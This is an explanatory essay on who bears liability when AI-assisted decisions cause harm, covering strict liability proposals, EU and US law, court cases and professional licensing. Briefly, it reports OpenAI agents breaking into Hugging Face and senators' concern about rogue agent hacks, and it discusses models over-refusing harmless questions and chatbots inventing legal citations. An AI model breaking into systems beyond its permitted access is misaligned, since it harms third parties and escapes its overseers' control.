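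A developer can avoid liability for the whole loss if a court finds that someone's later act was a superseding cause, an intervening event so unexpected that the developer should no longer be liable for what followed. A reviewer's ordinary inattention will seldom qualify, since anyone who sells software whose output people will check can expect them to miss errors. A reviewer's decision to approve a known error out of spite might qualify.

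Drug manufacturers have a more dependable protection. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which nearly all American states apply in some form, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, and generally need not warn the patient. The reason is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. Courts also apply the doctrine to many devices that patients can get only through a doctor, such as implants. The doctrine doesn't protect a manufacturer that gave the doctor a poor warning or sold a contaminated batch. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court also denied the doctrine's full protection to a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to patients.

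The developer of a diagnostic system would benefit from similar treatment. It could warn doctors that its software misses small tumours and leave them to act on the warning. This is sensible if the doctor has time to examine the scan again. If the hospital allows two minutes per scan, the warning will do little for the patient but may still protect the developer from liability.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that as long as the law places liability on the person involved at the moment of decision, companies that design AI systems have a reason to include such a person, even one who cannot affect the outcome. They think that, although the law is uncertain, a doctor who follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the algorithm's developer, and that this discourages developers from offering fully autonomous diagnosis. IDx-DR, one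 of the few systems that diagnose without a doctor, has its own malpractice insurance.

### Should AI developers be strictly liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is a leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people pay for the harm these activities cause even if they took reasonable precautions, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous when done carefully. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would add compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. These measures are partly an answer to the problem Shavell described, since damages after a catastrophe might exceed what a company could pay.

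The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes a narrower proposal in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers of the largest general-purpose models strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design and training. The bill would exempt deployers and void contracts that force them to reimburse the developer, so a developer could gain little by requiring its customer's staff to sign off on decisions. A family whose insurance claim was wrongly refused would still have to rely on existing law.

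Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School makes the main case against strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to rob a crypto wallet. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. He finds it implausible that the original developer should pay in either case merely for having released the model. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that a developer can neither foresee all the harms nor easily insure against them.

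Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they collect only part of the benefit. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses will train its model to refuse too many harmless questions. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the information was unjustified. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) proposes keeping strict liability and adding a subsidy for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model answers any particular question. The government would have to subsidise specific answers in specific circumstances, which he considers unworkable.

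This seems right for general-purpose models but less persuasive when applied to the insurer. A claims system does one job, its errors are fairly predictable, and most of its benefits go to the company and to customers who pay for them. It would be reasonable to hold deployers strictly liable for decisions made by systems like this, and to hold developers of general-purpose models liable only for negligence.

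Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, or did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A diagnostic chatbot that invented plainly false information might meet that test, but one that suggested a plausible but incorrect diagnosis would not.

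He accepts that liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, so he wants regulators or independent experts to check the models before anything goes wrong. An insurer has a similar reason not to audit its own reviewers. Audit records would do it less harm under strict liability, because it must pay whether or not the review was careless.

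## Who pays for harm done by AI under current law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective software. It applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older ones.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final draft of the same law, legislators made clear that this includes AI. An AI system counts whether it runs on the customer's own machines or over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, and so is one that builds a system for its own use. An insurer that only buys its claims software normally isn't a manufacturer.

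### Which losses the directive covers

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Companies cannot claim compensation. Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes for Austrian readers.

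The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. When decisions approved by office workers cause harm, it is mostly of these kinds. A refused loan costs the applicant money, and a biased hiring tool discriminates, but neither causes physical injury or property damage. Victims of such decisions have to rely on other law, under which having a human reviewer may still protect the company from liability.

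The family with the burst pipe would have trouble using the directive. The unpaid claim is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The ruined floor is property damage, but the family would have to show that the claims software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a bad insurance decision does not fit that test well.

AI that gives advice raises a further difficulty, because information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information too, and the victim would reply that software that produces such advice is itself defective. The directive doesn't clearly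 settle which of them is right.

### When a doctor misses the error

Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, a doctor approves the report, and the delay causes the patient a loss of €100,000. A court finds the doctor 40% to blame. In an American state that divides losses by fault, the developer might owe only €60,000. Under the directive, the developer owes the patient the full €100,000, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability.

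The developer can then try to recover €40,000 from the hospital, if national law allows it. The doctor's signature therefore still helps the developer somewhat, but only in a second dispute, which the developer must pay for and might lose. The directive does let a court reduce the award if the victim was at fault, so a developer of a health app may gain more from telling patients to check its output than a hospital supplier gains from telling doctors to do so.

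Human review could also affect whether the product is defective. A court must consider the instructions and the reasonably foreseeable use, so a developer might argue that software sold for use by a radiologist need not be as safe as software that works alone. But the developer can also foresee that a radiologist with two minutes per scan will miss things.

Few patients could prove a defect in a neural network without help. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant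 need only show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A hospital that built its own AI system might have to hand over a log showing that its doctors spent two minutes on each approval. Under strict liability, the log would do little extra harm to the hospital's case, because the injured person would not have to prove negligence.

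Directives take effect through national legislation, and Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian bill had ended on 12 November and the government had still not put it before parliament. The Court of Justice does not let one private party enforce an untransposed directive against another, so an Austrian injured by new software in January may have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording permits.

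The United Kingdom still has a 1987 statute based on the old European directive. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold without hardware. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review in 2025.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. If a victim showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, in some cases the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

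The draft would have given companies an unusual reason to keep human sign-off. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then assessed the advice and acted on it. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace such harm to the person's conduct and so needed no extra help. An insurer with no claims handler could therefore have faced the presumption, while one with a handler could have argued that it didn't apply. The draft did not define how much assessment was enough, so an insurer might have tried to qualify with a cursory review.

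On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while the centre-right wanted less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

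The debate followed an incident in the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new product rules would be little use in such a case, because Hugging Face is a company and could not claim under them, and because a developer can avoid liability by proving that it neither marketed the system nor put it into service. Van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development as well.

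The division only partly follows party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, among those who see gaps in the law. But Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, so a revival looks unlikely while she holds that view.

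### Companies that answer for what their AI says

German courts have been deciding AI cases under ordinary law. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment of 28 May 2026, concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary began with "yes" and accused the publisher of subscription traps and dubious business practices. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

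The court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of the claims. It held that the summaries are Google's own statements, because the AI wrote new assertions in its own words and only Google can influence the algorithms. German courts can order someone to stop such an interference without finding them at fault, so an employee's approval of the summary would not have prevented the injunction. The result might differ in a claim for damages, which normally requires intent or negligence, but the publishers had not asked for any.

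Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people remain liable for a statement even if readers could have found out it was false. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. A company that tells its customers to verify everything could face the same objection. The judges thought Google could compare its summaries with the sources but did not require a person to do it, so an automated check might be enough.

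*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on this position. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and courts in Frankfurt and Hamm reached similar conclusions under competition law. However, PulseAugur's *Berlin court* describes a contrary decision. A perfume company objected to Google's AI Overviews showing its brand beside cheaper alternatives, and the judges treated the summaries as a new format for search results, over which Google lacks decisive control.

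The Munich decision may not last either, because Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of these questions for the whole country.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. The article also raises its own concern that nobody can make AI answers 100% correct. But a company can survive liability without perfect answers, as long as its errors cost less than the service earns.

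In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In its defence, it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees. The chatbot's message had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the website to believe. The decision doesn't bind other courts, since the tribunal handles small claims.

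Because the case rested on negligence, evidence that staff had tested the chatbot on the airline's fare rules might have helped Air Canada. Having staff approve every message would have made less sense. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, and every affected customer sued and cost the airline C$650, errors would cost an average of C$6.50 per answer. Even a reviewer who caught every error, at C$60 an hour, would save the airline money only by spending less than six and a half minutes on each answer. Most customers would not sue over C$650, so the airline would probably spend less by paying the few who did.

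### Blaming the AI or its vendor in the United States

California now forbids one version of the airline's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore can't improve its legal position by removing its staff and then blaming the AI.

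AB 316 does not impose strict liability, however. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else, as when a developer points to the doctor who approved the scan.

A federal case in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns the vendor's liability. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used the software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

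In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

Workday would have a stronger defence if recruiters made the decisions themselves, so a vendor has a reason to insist that its customers employ recruiters. But Judge Lin also relied on the allegation that the software recommended candidates, so a recruiter who simply accepts its recommendations may not help the vendor much. Such a recruiter helps the employer even less. An employer can be liable under American law for a hiring practice that unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended this, and a recruiter who approves a biased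 list leaves the bias in place.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to put more of the loss on developers. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, so a reviewer's inattention alone would not normally make the deployer liable. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability in contracts with deployers.

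In autumn 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

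### What developers put in their contracts

A developer and a deployer can agree by contract which of them ultimately bears a loss. Developers usually write the first draft, and many require the customer to check the output. OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024 made users responsible for evaluating the output's accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". They also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

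Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, required a qualified professional to review decisions affecting consumers in fields such as insurance and health care before those decisions became final. A home insurer that used Anthropic's models to decide claims without any human claims handlers would have broken those terms, even if it never made a mistake.

A cap on the developer's liability can leave most of the loss with the deployer. Suppose the insurer decides 25,000 disputed claims a year and pays $500,000 a year for the software, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer would expect to make 250 errors a year without a reviewer and pay policyholders $4 million. It could recover at most $500,000 from the developer, or $20 per decision. The developer would reach the cap after about 31 errors, so under the contract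 it would save nothing by preventing the other 219.

The contract may also let the developer refuse to pay if nobody reviewed the output. The insurer then needs a signature on each decision to protect its $20. A rubber-stamp approval, which costs $2, is enough unless the developer can show how little time the reviewer spent.

Many developers also give indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer's losses if someone else sues. These commonly cover copyright claims over the output, but seldom cover claims over a wrong decision. Sometimes the customer has to indemnify the developer, for example if the customer's misuse of the system leads to a lawsuit.

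Contracts can restore some of the protection that the EU directive removes from developers. No contract term can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but a hospital can promise to reimburse the developer if the hospital's doctor fails to check a scan. If the patient then collects €100,000 from the developer, the developer can recover that amount from the hospital. With such a clause, the developer again benefits from having a doctor in the process.

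Consumers who use AI agents may also have to cover losses themselves. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that clients who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The EU directive would not help such a customer in Europe, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

American payment rules generally protect consumers from unauthorised transfers, but not from transfers by a person they allowed to use their account, unless they have told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Regulators wrote that exception with people in mind, so whether it covers AI agents is open to argument. If it does, a consumer who personally approves each payment may catch the agent's mistakes, but will still pay for any they miss.

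## Licensed professions that require a human signature

A contract that requires human review binds only the companies that agree to it, so an insurer that dislikes one developer's terms can buy a model from another. A law that reserves a task for licensed people also binds the insurer's competitors, so they can't openly undercut it by dropping the signature. The person who signs also risks having their license suspended, and their employer can't take on that penalty for them as it can by paying a fine.

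Such a law requires the insurer to use a reviewer, but the insurer can still choose one who rubber-stamps the AI's decisions. Suppose a state allowed only licensed specialists to decide claims, and a specialist who lost their licence would lose $500,000 of future income. If the AI gets 0.1% of decisions wrong and the court looks only at the signature, careful review costs the insurer $54.16 more per decision than rubber-stamping. The threat of losing a licence outweighs that saving only if at least one rubber-stamped decision in about 9,200 leads to a specialist losing their licence. A specialist who spends two minutes on each decision gets through 240 a day and would reach 9,200 in less than eight weeks. Licensing bodies rarely act that fast. A licence rule therefore preserves the signature more reliably than it preserves careful review, unless it also specifies what the signer must do before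 signing.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every brief and motion in an American federal civil case, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. By filing the document, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports its arguments. In 1989 the Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", which means the lawyer who signs is still responsible if a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the brief.

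The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Vaquill, a legal-data company, points out that the association told managing lawyers to set clear policies on these tools but gave no figure for how much checking is enough, because that depends on the tool and the task.

England's High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million against a bank, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to fictitious cases. Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers must check any AI research they rely on against authoritative sources, including research done by somebody else. The court referred the lawyers to their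 regulators.

Lawyers have continued to file invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

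These figures don't prove that the penalties have failed, because lawyers are also using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs contained no errors. But in each of the 587 cases, a professional's duty to check did not keep invented material out of court. Prosecutors and judges have made the same mistake. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge in a May 2026 Georgia case as having relied on invented citations. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

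Most penalties are smaller. Among the American lawyer entries, Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38, and found a professional sanction in 116. Lying about the mistake tends to increase the penalty. *‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer with no disciplinary record in 30 years lost her licence for six months after she lied about using ChatGPT. The European Court of Human Rights has barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over repeated errors and invented citations, according to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*.

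A rough calculation shows how the risk of suspension can make checking citations worthwhile when a fine alone would not. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour takes five minutes to look up each one. Checking them all costs $500. If one unchecked brief in ten contained an invented case, and half of those briefs led to a $3,000 penalty, skipping the check would cost the lawyer an average of $150 per brief. If one in ten of the lawyers who were caught also lost $100,000 of income through a suspension, the average would rise to $650.

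Courts do not always punish lawyers who sign a filing without properly reviewing it. American lawyers who appear outside their own state often need a local lawyer to file for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, accepted responsibility for the brief's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. Excusing signers for that reason would give firms a reason to send briefs late.

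Invented citations are unusually easy to catch because the other side has a strong incentive to check them. Hicks notes that AI can also produce arguments that harm the client in ways that are hard to notice. If a brief cites real cases but makes bad arguments, the lawyer who signed it may never learn of the problem, and the client may not either.

A licence rule also can't stop clients from doing without the profession. Even if it keeps law firms from undercutting one another by dropping the signature, a free chatbot can still undercut them all. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, more than lawyers do. They use the same chatbots and must also sign their filings, but they have no licence to lose, and courts often let them off with a warning.

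### Doctors and refusals of treatment

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, health insurers may not let an AI system refuse, delay or reduce treatment on the ground that the patient doesn't need it. Only a doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

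The insurer may still let AI approve requests by itself, so the law makes denials more expensive to process than approvals. If a doctor's review costs $30, the insurer gains nothing by contesting a $25 blood test. For a $50,000 operation, the cost of the review hardly matters, but a hasty review is still cheaper than a careful one. The duty to consider the patient's history ought to prevent hasty reviews, but some insurers' doctors have reportedly denied claims in bulk without opening the files. In Texas, SB 815 lets the state insurance department check beyond the doctor's signature by auditing how health plans use AI in these reviews, as the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* explains.

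Several states also restrict AI in therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar law that year. Utah requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and Oregon bars chatbots from using the title "nurse", according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).

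Whether such laws apply depends heavily on how a company describes its product. A start-up that sells AI therapy in Illinois needs a licensed therapist, but someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about their depression will usually get an answer that no therapist has seen.

### The engineer's seal

American states require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for most public structures. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which generally means having directed and personally supervised it. An engineer who seals plans drawn up without their supervision, an offence known as plan stamping, can lose their licence even if the structure is sound.

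The National Society of Professional Engineers takes the strict view that an engineer who reviews finished drawings without having taken part in the design has not been in responsible charge. By that standard, a claims handler who approves a finished AI draft would fail even after an hour of careful review.

In a 2024 case, the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI to produce design documents and given them only a cursory review. The client then found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to the use of AI, but it concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge. What responsible charge requires is less clear when AI produces a whole design in minutes. An engineer might set the requirements, choose between alternatives and recalculate the critical loads. Many states already let an engineer adopt another's plans after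 a full review of this kind, and that seems a sensible model for AI designs.

In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the new connection would hold. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, argued that engineers customarily left connections to the fabricator. Missouri's licensing board revoked his and his project engineer's licences, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Under Missouri law, Gillum's seal made him responsible for the connection regardless of who had designed it.

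The seal did not prevent the deaths in Kansas City, but it kept the engineers from passing the blame to a subcontractor. Much engineering work also needs no seal. Many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so most American engineers work without a licence. The United Kingdom has no general licence for engineers.

### The audit partner's name

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge has had to sign the audit report in their own name since 2008. EU law also requires a named auditor's signature. In the United States, the firm signs, but since 2017 it has had to name the partner in a public filing with the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

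In Britain, the partner's signature on an audit report makes it easy for regulators, investors and future clients to connect a bad audit with a person. Signing alone does not make the partner personally liable for damages, but an auditor who knowingly or recklessly includes something misleading in the report can face prosecution.

Neither the American nor the British audit regulator has relaxed the partner's responsibility for audits that use AI. The American regulator's staff reported in 2024 that firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and expected this work to be supervised like any other. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting the use of AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms tested the tools before use but did not formally monitor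 their effect on audit quality, so a partner can sign an audit without anyone at the firm knowing whether the tools made it better or worse.

Audit provides some of the most direct evidence on whether a personal signature improves work, because researchers can compare audits before and after the rules changed, but the results are mixed. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found that after Britain's signature rule took effect, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. But the rule arrived during the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be careful. A study of the Dutch signature rule found no improvement. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no consistent change in quality after American firms began naming their partners in a separate filing, which is a weaker measure than a signature.

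### Prescriptions without a doctor's signature

Utah is testing the removal of the human signature requirement. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies with promising products. In January 2026 it let Doctronic, a health-technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. Utah also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

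The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional prescribed them. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The patient answers questions online, and the AI checks a national pharmacy database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug category before the AI could renew that category alone, and then a random 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes doctors checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. In July the company expected to move to full automation soon, but *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that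 a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

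Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve on the information the AI had gathered. If doctors reviewed only a random tenth of the renewals, they would catch about two of the 22, and the pharmacy would fill the rest. Some of those would be harmless, since the doctors had asked for more information and had not necessarily found a danger. The AI would also send about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

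These are early figures from a small sample, and the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, which wants to show that its AI can work alone. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

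In the spring, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot, which its members had learned about from the news. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state continued the pilot but removed several drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board.

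Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, but it is less clear whether a patient could win a claim against the company. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because the question had not come before them.

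In October, Nolla Health announced that Utah would let its AI issue first prescriptions, starting with acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription in advance |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
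| 3 | No figure announced | A 10% sample each month, plus every referral and side effect |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic's 91% agreement with its first reviewers would not have been enough. A treatment that seriously harmed 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100, so the safety target is less demanding than it sounds. That may be acceptable for acne, but a state that used the same test for heart drugs would be taking a considerable risk.

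### Licensing the firm

England has loosened its rules differently. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Its cheapest letter costs £2. At £120 an hour, one minute of a solicitor's time would use up the whole fee, so having a solicitor sign off each letter makes no sense once the product works reliably.

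The regulator allowed this because named solicitors remain accountable for everything the firm produces. The client must approve each step, and the system is not allowed to suggest case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents. Philip Young, a co-founder, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. The solicitors will then supervise the system as a whole, and the risk of losing their licences gives them a reason to do it well.

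Some American bills would license the AI service itself. Stewart (2025), in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, explains that the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

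The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model state bill that would let a company obtain a licence to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI. Versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the current text automatically gives a company a two-year provisional licence if the state does not decide within 90 days. The company keeps the licence only if its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. The company must name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not be automatically liable for what the AI does.

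The threat of losing a licence could be a stronger incentive for a company than for a doctor. A doctor who loses a licence stops treating a few thousand patients, while a company would lose its entire business in the state. But a company with few assets can close and its founders can start another, which a struck-off doctor cannot do. The bill's insurance and bonding requirements would help prevent this, though its cap on some damages for companies in state pilot schemes would weaken their effect.

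### Whom the licences protect

Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their incomes. Some evidence supports him. In March 2026 members of the American Medical Association proposed that the association draft laws to keep AI from replacing doctors in prescribing, and to stop medical boards from licensing AI "providers". The resolution (AMA, 2026) set no level of performance at which the ban would end, so it would have protected doctors' jobs even from an AI that made fewer mistakes than they do.

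In October the association took a more flexible position. It now accepts that an AI system could earn authority for a defined clinical task by showing good results, though it would not call this a licence to practise medicine. Nonalgorithmic, written by the physician Azra Bihorac, also points out that Cicero's bill protects some commercial interests of its own. The bill would require an advisory board to approve, by a two-thirds majority, any rule that materially restricted what an AI provider may do. Smith's point about blood thinners is correct regardless of how it affects doctors' incomes.

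Research on whether licensing improves the work of human professionals is mixed. Economists who studied early twentieth-century America found that licensing midwives reduced deaths in childbirth by roughly 7%. But in a 2015 White House review of the literature, only two of 12 studies linked stricter licensing to better quality, while prices usually rose.

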